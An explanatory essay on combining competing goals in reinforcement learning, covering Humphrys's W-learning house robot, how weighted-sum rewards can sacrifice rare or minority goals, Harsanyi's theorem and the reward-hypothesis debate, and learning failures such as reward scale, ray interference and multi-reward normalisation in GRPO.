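# Combining competing goal-seeking sub-agents without a global reward, and why a single reward can lose minority goals

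## What does it mean for one agent to contain several goal-seekers?

Action selection is the problem of deciding which of several conflicting goals determines a single body's next action. A household robot that has to clean the floor, recharge and put out fires faces this problem at every step. There may be dirt to the east, a charging point to the west and smoke to the north, but the robot can move in only one direction at a time. The usual approach in machine learning is to add all the goals into one score, called a global reward, and train one learner to maximize it. An alternative is to give each goal its own small learner, called a sub-agent, and let the sub-agents compete for control of the body. The computer scientist Mark Humphrys developed a version of this alternative in the 1990s and called it W-learning.

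In his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (1997), Humphrys separates two problems that he thinks the literature often confused. The first is choosing actions to pursue a single goal, such as which way to step to reach a plug. The second is choosing between goals that run in parallel, mostly interfere with each other, and may never be finished, such as cleaning, since there will always be more dirt. He uses "action selection" only for the second. Prescott, writing on how action selection evolved in animals, defines it similarly, as "resolving conflicts between competing behavioral alternatives".

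Humphrys's own test case is the household robot, which *The House Robot problem* puts in a simulated house of 15 by 15 squares, where people wander from one entrance to another and drop dirt. The robot should pick up the dirt, return to its base to recharge and to empty a bag that holds ten pieces, keep out of the family's way, follow strangers so that its camera records them, and put out any fire by moving onto the burning square. Humphrys wanted a hard selection problem that was easy to think about, and did not try to imitate real robot sensors. The problem is hard partly because no fixed ranking of the goals gives the best behaviour. For example, a robot that ignored all dirt until the last fire was out would walk past dirt on its route. A good policy has to interleave the goals, partly satisfying one on the way to another.

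The sub-agents in this report share one body, so only one action happens per step, and it affects all of them. A sub-agent whose proposal loses may still receive its reward, if the chosen action also moves the body towards that sub-agent's goal. In research on multi-agent learning, "agents" usually means several bodies that each act at every step. For example, of two robots in one house, one can vacuum while the other fights a fire.

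### How a learner puts a value on an action

Both the usual design and Humphrys's alternative use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numeric rewards. At each step the learner observes a state x, takes an action a, arrives in a new state y and receives a reward r, which may be zero or negative. For the house robot, the state is a list of eight readings. Five give the directions of the nearest dirt, the plug, the nearest wall, the nearest person and the nearest smoke. The other three record whether the bag is full, whether the person is family, a stranger or not yet identified, and whether the smoke comes through a wall. The robot can move in one of eight compass directions or stay put. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

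In *Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks*, Lin (1993) observes that giving an agent a mechanism that generates rewards amounts to giving it a goal, and that an agent with several tasks may have several such mechanisms.

A learner that cared only about the next reward would never walk to a distant plug, so it tries to maximise a discounted total:

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

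The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much future rewards count now. A reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ. The Q-value Q(x,a) is the discounted total reward that the learner expects if it takes action a in state x and acts as well as it can from then on. Once it has accurate Q-values, its best policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

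Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these numbers from experience. After each step the learner makes one correction:

Q(x,a) ← (1 − α)·Q(x,a) + α·(r + γ·max Q(y,b))

The maximum is over all actions b that the learner could take in the new state y. The last bracket adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best next action, as the learner currently estimates it. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, controls how far the old estimate moves toward this sum.

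Watkins used the example of an animal on its way to a waterhole. Suppose the path runs from state x to y to z, drinking at z gives a reward of 10, and no other step gives a reward. We set γ = 0.6, the value Humphrys used for the house robot, and α = 1 to simplify the arithmetic, and start all Q-values at zero.

- On the first trip, the steps from x and from y earn nothing and lead to states that still have no value, so their Q-values stay at 0. Drinking at z gets the value 10.
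- On the second trip, the step from y leads to a state now worth 10, so its Q-value becomes 0.6 × 10 = 6. The step from x still has the value 0, because the learner corrected it before it corrected y.
- On the third trip, the step from x leads to a state worth 6, and its Q-value becomes 0.6 × 6 = 3.6.

The reward now raises the value of x, two steps earlier, so the animal will set out from x although nothing good happens there. It would turn down an immediate reward of 3 with nothing after it, because the walk is worth 3.6. With γ = 0.5 the walk would be worth only 2.5, and the animal would take the immediate reward.

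The learner needs no map of the world and no memory of its route, but it does need many repeated visits. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to the correct values if the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the learner keeps a separate table entry for every pair of state and action, it tries every pair infinitely often, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The house robot meets none of the first three conditions. It senses the direction of an object but not its distance, so different situations can look identical. Its readings allow 1.2 million states, which with nine actions makes 10.8 million pairs, too many to store comfortably or visit often enough. Humphrys replaced the table with neural networks, which estimate many values from shared parameters, and the proof does not cover them. Other designs could therefore do better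 than a single Q-learner here, although none could under ideal conditions.

### Three ways to build the robot

The most direct design is one learner with one global reward. For the house robot, Humphrys gave 5 points for putting out a fire, 1 for picking up dirt and 0.1 for arriving at the plug. He subtracted 1 point for getting in the way of family, 0.1 for each step a stranger was in the house unseen, and 0.1 for each step a fire existed, plus a further 0.5 if the fire was large. The learner receives all of this as a single number per step, which doesn't show which goal each point came from. Some of the reward must be noise to the robot, since it is based on the state of the house and includes penalties for fires the robot cannot see.

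Writing such a reward function is harder than it looks. In an earlier attempt, Humphrys accidentally wrote one for which the best policy was to hop in and out of the plug endlessly. He calls reward functions the "black art" of the field, and suspects that the odd-looking numbers in many published papers came from long trial and error.

Hierarchical Q-learning, which Lin proposed in 1993, splits the work between several learners and a switch. Lin describes it as a divide-and-conquer technique with three steps: design a hierarchy of skills, learn the elementary skills, then learn a higher-level skill that coordinates them. He left the first step to humans, who he thought could find a good design fairly quickly. Lin's sub-tasks fitted together into one larger task, but *Multi-Module Reinforcement Learning* points out that the same architecture can serve goals that merely compete and interfere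 with each other. Humphrys, who wrote that paper, built it for the house robot with five sub-agents.

| Sub-agent | What it senses | When it receives 1 instead of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | Direction of nearest dirt; whether the bag is full | The robot picks up dirt |
| Plug | Direction of the plug | The robot arrives at the plug |
| Stranger | Direction and identity of nearest person | A person identified as a stranger is visible |
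| Family | Direction and identity of nearest person | The robot is not on the same square as a family member |
| Fire | Direction of nearest smoke; whether it comes through a wall | The robot puts out a fire |

These private rewards are much easier to write than the global one. With only two possible rewards, the exact numbers do not affect which actions the sub-agent prefers, as long as the good event has a higher reward than its absence. The learning problems are also smaller. The plug sub-agent has ten possible states, and all five sub-agents together have 110. With nine actions, that makes 990 values to learn, few enough to store in ordinary tables. The sub-agents can also learn from the same experience. When the robot takes a step, each sub-agent reads its own part of the old and new state, computes its own reward and updates its own Q-value, regardless of which one proposed the step.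 During this phase Humphrys chose the winner at random, so that no sub-agent would miss part of its world because others kept getting control.

The switch then learns a second set of values, Q(x,i), where i stands for a sub-agent rather than an action. Suppose there is smoke to the north and dirt to the east. The fire sub-agent proposes north, the dirt sub-agent proposes east, and the other three make their own proposals. The switch looks up the value of handing control to each of the five in this state and executes the action of the sub-agent with the highest value. It must still handle all 1.2 million states, but it chooses among five sub-agents that have already learned sensible actions. Humphrys considers this clearly easier than learning every action from scratch.

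However, the switch learns its values from the global reward, so a sub-agent for a rare or low-scoring goal can learn to reach that goal well and still get control only where the switch predicts a gain in total global reward. Humphrys acknowledged that hierarchical Q-learning still needed a global reward function, and he set out to remove it.

The peer design came from examining what the switch had learned. Humphrys's *An abstract decentralised model of mind* reports that the switch had learned, for example, that the dirt sub-agent should win when dirt is visible, and that otherwise the plug sub-agent should win when the plug is visible. He argued that the sub-agents could have supplied this information themselves, from their private rewards alone. A Q-learner's values record both which action is best and how much worse the alternatives are, but most designs use them only to find the best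 action.

In the peer design, each sub-agent therefore sends the arbitrator a proposed action and a number, the W-value, that sets how strongly it competes in the current state. The arbitrator executes the action with the highest W-value. It has no reward and learns nothing. The sub-agents have no information about each other's existence, and any one of them could control the body alone if the others were absent.

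Humphrys's simplest illustration is a foraging animal with a "Food" sub-agent and a "Hide" sub-agent. Hide always proposes the same action with the same strength. Food competes strongly when the animal is carrying no food and weakly when it has some. As a result, the animal goes out, finds food and takes it home to eat in safety, although neither sub-agent contains that plan and no component above them wrote it. This works only if each sub-agent's strength tracks what it stands to lose. Otherwise, the animal will take the wrong action, and there is no global reward to correct the mistake.

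Such a system works "without a global reward" in the sense that neither the sub-agents nor the arbitrator learns from one. A designer can still judge the finished robot as a whole, counting fires and dirt to decide which collection of sub-agents keeps a better house. Humphrys scored whole robots with points of this kind. Someone also still has to write the individual rewards, deciding that there will be a sub-agent for fire and what counts as success for it.

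### Older versions of the idea

Little of the peer architecture was new in 1997, and Humphrys credited his sources. The oldest are ethology, the study of animal behaviour, and the drive models that he traces to Clark Hull's work in the 1940s. In these models, each drive, such as hunger or fear, has a strength, and the strongest drive determines what the animal does.

Selfridge (1959), in *Pandemonium*, brought a similar competition into computing, for recognising patterns rather than choosing actions. Many simple units, which he called demons, examine an input in parallel. In the letter-recognition version in Oxford University Press's textbook *Sensation & Perception, 4e*, a "decision demon" has no access to the input and picks the letter whose demon responds most strongly, which is how Humphrys's gate works too. Selfridge chose this design because parallel processing often made data easier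 to handle, and because nearly independent modules were easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact at once. But Humphrys, in *Related work*, objects that the scheme does not carry over directly to choosing actions. A letter demon can measure how closely the input resembles its letter, but it is much less clear what a fire-fighting demon should measure, or what would show afterwards that it had been the correct one to pick.

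Humphrys took the word "agent", meaning a part of a mind, from Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986). Its *Prologue* proposes that a mind can be built from many small processes, each mindless by itself, and its section *Conflict* describes a child in whom Play competes with Eat and Sleep. Minsky's agents have superiors, though, and a long conflict between two agents weakens their superior against its own rivals.

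The most direct model came from robotics. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) observed that a robot often has several goals, some in conflict, whose importance changes with the situation. For example, getting off a railway track matters more than inspecting it once a train is coming. Brooks built control in layers. The first was a complete system that only avoided obstacles, and he then added a layer for wandering and another for exploring. The layers pursue their goals at the same time, and a higher layer can replace a lower one's output with its own. The designer sets the order of precedence in this design, which Brooks called a subsumption architecture. Humphrys kept the parallel layers but dropped the fixed ranking, so that one sub-agent can override another in some states and give way to it in others. Brooks's hierarchy is the special case in which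 the higher layer wins whenever it competes.

All of these left open where the strengths should come from. Ethologists had many ideas about what a drive strength ought to represent but no reliable procedure for calculating it. Toby Tyrrell, who built a working drive model for a simulated animal in 1993, had to design the strengths by hand, giving "avoid predator" a high strength when a predator was in view and a low one when it was not. Humphrys proposed letting each sub-agent derive its strength from the Q-values it had already learned.

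## When does adding goals into one reward sacrifice the small ones?

A learner with accurate Q-values in every state can still neglect a goal, because the policy that maximises its reward may leave that goal out. Whether this happens depends on how the designer combined the goals. The most common method is a weighted sum, one form of scalarisation, which means turning several rewards into one number. The designer writes a reward for each goal, multiplies each by a fixed weight, and adds the results at every step:

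r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Humphrys's global reward for the house robot is roughly of this kind. The formula applies at each step, but it also determines how the learner ranks whole policies, because adding up rewards and averaging over chance events both preserve weighted sums. If V₁ is the expected discounted total that a policy earns for goal 1, V₂ the total for goal 2, and so on, the learner maximises w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ. *AETDICE* (2026), a paper on learning with several rewards, notes that linear weights therefore reduce the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward. This is convenient because Q-learning then works unchanged, but a goal's share of the total depends on how often its reward arrives as well as on its weight.

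### A goal that pays too rarely

A robot can either clean or patrol for fires. Each step it spends patrolling, it forgoes 0.2 points from cleaning. Patrolling catches a fire once every 1,000 steps on average, and the designer has set the reward for catching one at 100 points. Patrolling therefore earns 100/1,000 = 0.1 points per step and loses 0.2, so the optimal policy never patrols. It would patrol only if catching a fire earned more than 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 points. Discounting doesn't change this, because with steady rates it multiplies the gain and the loss by the same amount.

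If a designer sets the reward at 100 for a fire and 1 for dirt, fires take priority once the robot has found one. But whether the robot goes looking for fires depends on 100 multiplied by how often patrols find one, which the designer may not know. If patrols caught a fire every 400 steps, the reward would average 0.25 per step and the robot would patrol. If the house later became safer, the robot should stop patrolling, even though nobody had changed the reward function.

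The loss is also all or nothing. A robot that patrols for a fraction f of its time changes its total by −0.1f per step, so the best f is zero. At 199 points per fire the optimal robot never patrols, and at 201 it always does. In a real house the floor is sometimes clean, and patrolling then loses no cleaning points. A robot that can sense this will patrol at those times, even if a fire is worth very little. A weighted sum therefore sacrifices a small goal only where that goal conflicts with something that earns more points.

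Adding rewards together can sacrifice an outnumbered goal just as it can a rare one. If ten goals each gain 1 point from an action and an eleventh loses 8, the unweighted total still rises by 2. In all these cases, the designer can protect the goal by raising its weight once someone has noticed the problem.

### A compromise that no weights select

Sometimes no choice of weights makes a policy that serves both goals score highest. Suppose a robot can follow one of three policies, with returns written as (cleaning, fire safety). One only cleans and gets (10,0), another only guards against fire and gets (0,10), and a third does some of both and gets (4,4). If cleaning has weight w and fire safety has weight 1 − w, the policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. For any w, at least one of the first two scores is 5 or more, so the third policy never scores highest.

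All three policies, including the compromise, are on the Pareto front, meaning that no available alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on another. On a graph with one goal on each axis, however, (4,4) lies below the straight line from (10,0) to (0,10), in a dent in the front. A weighted sum can select only points on the outer edge. If the compromise returned (6,6) instead, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

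The robot could instead toss a coin each morning to decide whether to clean all day or guard all day. Its average return would be (5,5), which beats the compromise's (4,4) on both goals, but every day it would leave one goal at zero. The compromise is therefore preferable only if the designer cares about more than the average. Suppose the designer thinks a day with a zero on either goal is worthless, and so scores returns by multiplying them. Which policy scores higher then depends on whether the returns are multiplied before or after averaging.

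| Policy | Average returns | Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | Product of the averages | Average of each day's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | (10,0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Guard only | (0,10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise | (4,4) | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Coin toss | (5,5) | 5 | 25 | 0 |

Researchers call the product of the averages a scalarised expected return, and the average of each day's product an expected scalarised return. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has a similar example, in which one policy averages 1.5 times as much as another on both objectives but scores zero in every episode. The right measure depends on who lives with the results. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) uses medical treatment to illustrate the case for scoring each run, since a patient weighing a cure against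 side effects cares about their own outcome rather than the average over all patients. The house robot's two goals probably differ in this respect, because the robot can clean up Monday's dirt on Tuesday but can't undo a fire that burns the house down on a cleaning day.

Scoring whole runs this way makes learning harder. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that a non-linear score does not split into the immediate and future parts that Q-learning's correction relies on. If the score is a product, the value of collecting one more piece of dirt depends on how much fire safety the robot has already achieved that day, which its current readings do not include. The designer can add running totals to the state, but two totals with ten levels each would increase the house robot's 1.2 million states to 120 million.

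### The best argument for adding

Although weighted sums can miss a sensible compromise, welfare economics gives the strongest reason to accept them as more than a convenience. Harsanyi (1955) proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that, under a few mild-looking assumptions about people's welfare, the overall judgement must be a weighted sum of the individual ones. The theorem applies equally to the goals of a single agent.

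It has two premises. The first is that each individual's ranking of risky prospects and the overall ranking both obey the axioms of expected utility theory. These require each ranking to compare every pair of prospects (completeness), contain no cycles (transitivity), and have no infinitely large jumps in value (continuity). They also require independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C. The second premise, a Pareto condition, is that two prospects are equally good overall if they are equally good for every individual.

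Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give an intuitive proof, which carries over to the robot. Compare two lotteries. In one, a coin decides whether both goals succeed or both fail. In the other, the coin decides which one of the two goals succeeds. Each goal has a 50% chance of success in either lottery, so by the Pareto condition the lotteries are equally good overall. Expected utility theory values a lottery at the average of its outcomes, which gives:

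½·V(both) + ½·V(neither) = ½·V(fire only) + ½·V(dirt only)

If we set V(neither) to zero, then V(both) = V(fire only) + V(dirt only), meaning the value of serving both goals is the sum of the values of serving each alone.

Anyone who wants a non-additive score, including the designer who multiplied returns, has to give up one of the premises. If each goal's own value is its expected return, averaging the daily products breaks the Pareto condition, because the first lottery sometimes produces a good day and the second never does. Multiplying the averages breaks independence, because (10,0) and (0,10) each score 0 but a coin toss between them scores 25.

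Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite critics who accept the Pareto condition for certain outcomes but reject it for risky ones, and others, including the economist Peter Diamond, who reject independence. Diamond was worried about fairness. When only one of two people can have something, tossing a coin seems better than handing it to one of them, but under independence the toss is no better. It is less clear that this objection applies inside a robot, because a cleaning goal has no claim to a fair chance unless it represents a person's interests.

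Even if we accept every premise, the theorem gives small goals little protection, because it establishes that weights exist but not how large they are. Under the Pareto condition stated above, a weight can be zero or negative. A stronger version, which counts a prospect as better overall if it is better for one individual and worse for none, makes every weight positive, but a weight can still be tiny.

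The theorem does not require adding raw points either. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare an outcome that gives two people 5 units of well-being each with one that gives 10 to one person and nothing to the other. The plain sums are equal, but if utility is the square root of well-being, the equal split wins by about 4.5 to 3.2. With the same square root, the robot's compromise of (4,4) scores 2 + 2 = 4, while (10,0), (0,10) and the coin toss each score about 3.2. An additive score can therefore favour balance if it applies a function with diminishing returns, such as the square root, to each goal's total for the whole day before adding.

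Curving the reward at each step would not have this effect. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) treats per-step scoring as a separate objective, in which every time step is its own trade-off. If the robot never earns more than one point at a time, taking square roots at each step changes nothing, since the square root of 1 is 1. So Harsanyi's theorem supports adding the right quantities, which may not be the per-step rewards an ordinary learner receives.

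### Can one reward express any set of goals?

Reinforcement learning's version of this argument is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a different claim, that the abilities we associate with intelligence arise because they help maximise reward. It assumes that one reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk.

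The most persuasive example in "Reward is Enough" is the game of Go. Early programs treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate objectives, which researchers found very hard to integrate. AlphaZero received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end, and it learned to balance influence against territory without a separate reward for either. This is good evidence that one reward can coordinate many sub-goals. However, the sub-goals in Go matter only because they help to win, so losing a corner doesn't matter if the player still wins the game. People in a household care about preventing dirt and preventing fire separately, and they have no final score that both goals merely serve.

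Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent should receive a vector of rewards, one per objective. They point to outcomes in the dents of the Pareto front, which no linear weights can select, and to lexicographic goals, where one objective has absolute priority and the others only break ties. With a finite list of outcomes, a very large weight can imitate absolute priority. This stops working when differences in the top goal can be arbitrarily small, because more cleaning can then outweigh a small enough increase in fire risk. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for lexicographic problems. But absolute priority is a dangerous way to protect a minority goal, because a robot that gives fire safety strict priority will never clean if every extra patrol slightly lowers the fire risk.

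Vamplew and colleagues also dispute Silver and colleagues' view that methods for several objectives are special cases. They argue that a single reward is just a vector of length one, so a method for vectors covers both. They seem to be right, although the agent still has to choose one action, so it needs some rule for ranking the vectors when goals conflict. A vector does keep the goals separate for longer, and an agent that has learned about each reward separately can adapt quickly when priorities change.

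Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a preference over possible histories can be expressed by a Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the latest observation and action, if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. The first four are the axioms of expected utility theory, which guarantee a score for complete histories. One could then reward each step with the change in that score, but this reward might depend on everything that had happened before. The fifth axiom removes that dependence by requiring that putting a given step in front of any two futures shrinks the strength of preference between them by a factor γ that depends only on that step.

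They also ask whether a single number can capture the trade-offs an autonomous taxi faces between safety, timeliness and energy use. Having several objectives does not by itself break any of the axioms, but adding a constraint can, as they show with a small two-action example. The same can happen with the house robot if its designer wants as much cleaning as possible, provided that average fire safety does not fall below a limit. Plan A cleans 2 rooms and exactly meets the limit. Plan B cleans 10 rooms but falls short by 1 unit, so A is better. Plan C cleans nothing and exceeds the limit by 5. If a coin toss decides between A and C, the robot cleans 1 room on average and exceeds the limit by 2.5. If it decides between B and C, the robot cleans 5 rooms on average and exceeds the limit by 2. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the one containing B is now better. This reversal violates the independence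 axiom, and no single reward reproduces it in general.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the same distinction between having many goals and having constrained ones. It argues that a fixed formula can combine many drives into one number, even if their weights change with context, as long as the state includes that context. A limit on risk is hard to handle this way, partly because the best policy may have to act at random, for example by foraging half the time, whereas a single reward always has an optimal policy without randomness.

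Suppose the patrolling robot's owner wants it to catch at least half the fires and spend the rest of its time cleaning, so it should patrol half the time. At 199 points per fire it never patrols, at 201 it always does, and at exactly 200 every split between patrolling and cleaning scores the same. No reward per fire makes patrolling half the time the uniquely best policy. Requiring a minimum share of fires caught is a natural way to protect a rare goal, because the requirement does not weaken when cleaning earns more points.

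*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows a different obstacle. If a designer specifies a task as a set of acceptable policies, then for some sets no Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal. For example, a robot might visit two rooms in turn and either clean or check for fire in each. The designer will accept either assignment, as long as the robot does one of each. If a Markov reward makes both assignments optimal, then both actions are optimal in each room. Cleaning both rooms is therefore optimal too, and the robot may never check for fire. The paper's own examples include an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks.

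They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. They tested 200 random tasks per setting in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the tasks, and there were more such tasks when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Random tasks are a weak guide to the ones people want, though. The two-room case has a simple remedy. If the state records what the robot did in the last room, a reward can favour doing the other thing next. Bowling and colleagues classify this counterexample as a violation of their fifth axiom and note that expanding the state resolves it. They reject another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, because the policies produce identical outcomes.

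These results suggest that the reward hypothesis holds reasonably well for goals that people are willing to trade off against each other at a fixed rate. It fails for limits and strict priorities, which someone worried about a minority goal might ask for.

### Goals that look ahead by different amounts

The discount factor causes a separate problem, even when everyone agrees on the weights. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates it with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

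| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers the next day, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table. Work is worth three times as much as play over the long run, but the agent never starts it because the best plan each day is to wait one more day.

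Splitting the agent into two sub-agents would not fix this. Working today would give the play sub-agent an expected loss of 0.5, while playing would give the work sub-agent an expected loss of only 0.3. If the agent follows the sub-agent with the larger expected loss, it will play every day.

Pitis proved that the difficulty is general. If each goal and the combined agent satisfy the expected utility axioms, the combination respects the Pareto condition, and preferences about tomorrow stay the same when tomorrow comes, then the combination can be Markov only if all the goals share one discount factor. Pitis's results support the ordinary weighted sum when the goals share one. Otherwise, each goal's weight has to shrink over time at that goal's own rate. After one day of play, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and one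 more day of play followed by work is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. Tracking these weights adds only one number per goal to the state.

With this repair, the weight on play relative to work falls to about 0.3% of its original level after ten days, so the short-sighted goal becomes a minority goal with almost no influence. Pitis recognises that full consistency lets the first day's preferences determine behaviour forever, and proposes mixing fresh weights back in at each step. In his example of an agent that gradually comes to value occasional play, one setting of this mixture leads it to play once, work for 14 days and then play every tenth day. With full consistency, it plays once and never again. How much weight to give past preferences is a value judgement that the mathematics doesn't settle.

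### Deliberate trade-offs and unintended losses

A robot that never patrols may be doing what its owner wants. With the original numbers, the robot gives up 200 points of cleaning for each fire it catches. If the owner knows this and still thinks catching a fire is worth only 100 points, dropping the patrols is a deliberate trade-off. If the owner objects, the loss was unintended and the weight was wrong. A weight is much easier to judge when it is stated as an exchange rate, such as 200 pieces of dirt for one fire, than as a bare number in a reward function.

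In the balance example, the owner could check the weights, approve every exchange rate, and still be surprised that the robot never chooses the compromise, because the problem comes from adding raw returns. Endless procrastination is unintended under any interpretation, since it ranks last in the table by the agent's own valuation.

Vamplew and colleagues argue that separate rewards make such losses easier to diagnose, because the agent can report which objective it gave up and what the alternatives were. A designer who trains on one total can get part of this benefit by logging fires and dirt separately. The designer can then see that a goal is going unserved, but not whether the optimal policy drops that goal or the learner failed to find a better policy.

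## Why can a learner miss a rare goal that its reward does include?

A robot that never patrols because patrolling lowers its total reward is following its reward correctly. But a learner can also neglect a goal that the best policy would serve. It then earns less reward than it could, so the neglect isn't a trade-off anyone chose when setting the weights.

Humphrys's robots without a global reward scored higher on that reward than the single Q-learner trained on it. He conceded that this could not happen in a Markov world with lookup tables and enough experience. But with function approximation, such as the neural networks his learner used, correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. Humphrys argued that the pursuit of large or frequent rewards can therefore drown out small or infrequent ones, and that the learner is liable to serve only the one or two main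 components of its reward.

### One estimate for two situations

Suppose the robot often reaches a doorway where it can turn aside (action 1) or carry on cleaning (action 2). In 99% of visits there is no smoke, and turning aside costs 0.1 points. In the other 1% there is smoke, and turning aside gains 5 points. The robot can sense the smoke, but its learner has only one shared number for the advantage of action 1 over action 2. The number that minimises the squared error over all visits is the average:

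0.99 × (−0.1) + 0.01 × 5 = −0.099 + 0.05 = −0.049

The single value learned across both cases is negative, so the robot keeps cleaning even when there is smoke. Over 1,000 visits, it ignores ten fires and misses out on 50 points. With separate table entries for "smoke" and "no smoke", it would learn values of +5 and −0.1 and act correctly in both cases.

No weight on fires makes the robot behave correctly in both situations, because one shared estimate can't represent two different preferences. If the designer doubles the gain from turning aside to 10, for example, the estimate becomes +0.001, and the robot turns aside at every visit, wasting 0.1 points on each of 990 visits.

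Real networks have many parameters, and one extra parameter that responds to smoke would solve this problem. The example therefore shows that sharing can make a learner miss a rare goal, but not that it always does. Humphrys's experiment doesn't show how much sharing affected his robot either. His sub-agents had separate learners, but they also had far smaller state spaces. When even a crude way of choosing between sub-agents beat hierarchical Q-learning, he attributed the result to the large state space.

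### Other ways to miss the fire

Shared parameters are only one of at least four causes, and they call for different remedies.

A learner may have too few samples. If smoke appears in 1% of visits, a robot that has made 100 visits has a 37% chance of never having seen any. A table doesn't help with this, but small sub-agents help somewhat. The fire sub-agent ignores dirt, people and the state of the bag, so what it learns from one fire applies to every situation with smoke in the same direction.

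Exploration can also stop too early. Suppose that when there is smoke, cleaning always earns 1 point, while turning aside earns 12 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 6. A learner that tries each action once and then always repeats the one that earned more has a 50% chance of choosing cleaning forever. The convergence proof for Q-learning excludes this case by requiring the learner to keep trying every action.

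The last cause is reward scale. A network usually changes its parameters in proportion to its error, so a goal with rewards in the thousands produces much larger corrections than one with rewards of single points. A difference in scale can be a deliberate way to prioritize one goal, but it can also be an accident of how the rewards were written.

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, measured the effect of reward scale by training one network to play 57 Atari video games. The games don't conflict, because playing one well doesn't limit the score possible in another, so any neglect was a failure of learning. They scored each game so that random play gets 0% and a human player 100%. When the standard agent learned from the games' original points, its median score was 0.3%, so it played about half the games no better than chance.

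The usual remedy was to clip rewards, which means limiting the size of each one. This raised the median to 59.7%, but it changes the objective, because the agent then aims for frequent rewards rather than large ones. Clipping also leaves differences between games with common rewards and games with rare ones. PopArt instead tracks the average and spread of returns in each game and uses them to normalize the learner's errors. When these statistics change, it adjusts the network's last layer to keep its predictions the same. With PopArt, the median was 107.0% on the original rewards and 110.7% on clipped rewards. The single learner had been failing at most of the games mainly because their returns differed in scale, and fixing this did not require a separate agent for each game.

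### Falling behind and staying behind

Hessel and colleagues noted that the size of an update also depends on how competent the agent is, since a more competent agent collects more reward. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) showed that this dependence can hold back a goal that is neither small nor rare.

They studied a learner that faces two situations, each with one correct action worth 1 point. The learner follows a policy gradient, meaning that it adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly and makes rewarded actions more likely. One of its parameters is a general preference for the first action over the second, which applies in both situations. If J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of acting correctly in each situation, J₂ changes at this rate:

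2·J₂²(1 − J₂)² − J₁(1 − J₁)·J₂(1 − J₂)

The first term is the learner's gain from experience of the second situation, and the second term is the harm from learning about the first situation. With J₁ = 0.5 and J₂ = 0.1, the rate is 0.0162 − 0.0225 = −0.0063, so the learner gets worse at the second situation while J₁ rises at a rate of about 0.10. This harm becomes small only once the learner has nearly mastered the first situation. Progress on the second is then very slow, because the learner seldom tries the correct action and so seldom receives the reward that would reinforce it.

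This pattern requires both shared parameters and a learner that generates its own training data. It disappeared when Schaul and colleagues used a table or separate networks, when they collected data with uniformly random actions, and when they told the learner the correct answers. The learner eventually masters both situations, but the delay can be long. With eight situations, each pause took exponentially longer to overcome than the one before. If a designer stops training during a pause, the agent will be missing a goal.

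### Several rewards in one language model

Developers now often train a language model on several rewards at once, such as rewards for a correct answer, the required format and a limited length. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt. GRPO adds up each response's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely.

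Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that this calculation erases useful differences. Suppose two responses are each scored on two rewards, and each reward is 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, which gives the same advantages. A response that satisfies both goals therefore gets no more credit than one that satisfies a single goal. Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding them.

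| Totals of the two responses | Advantages after normalising the sum | Advantages after normalising each reward, then adding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
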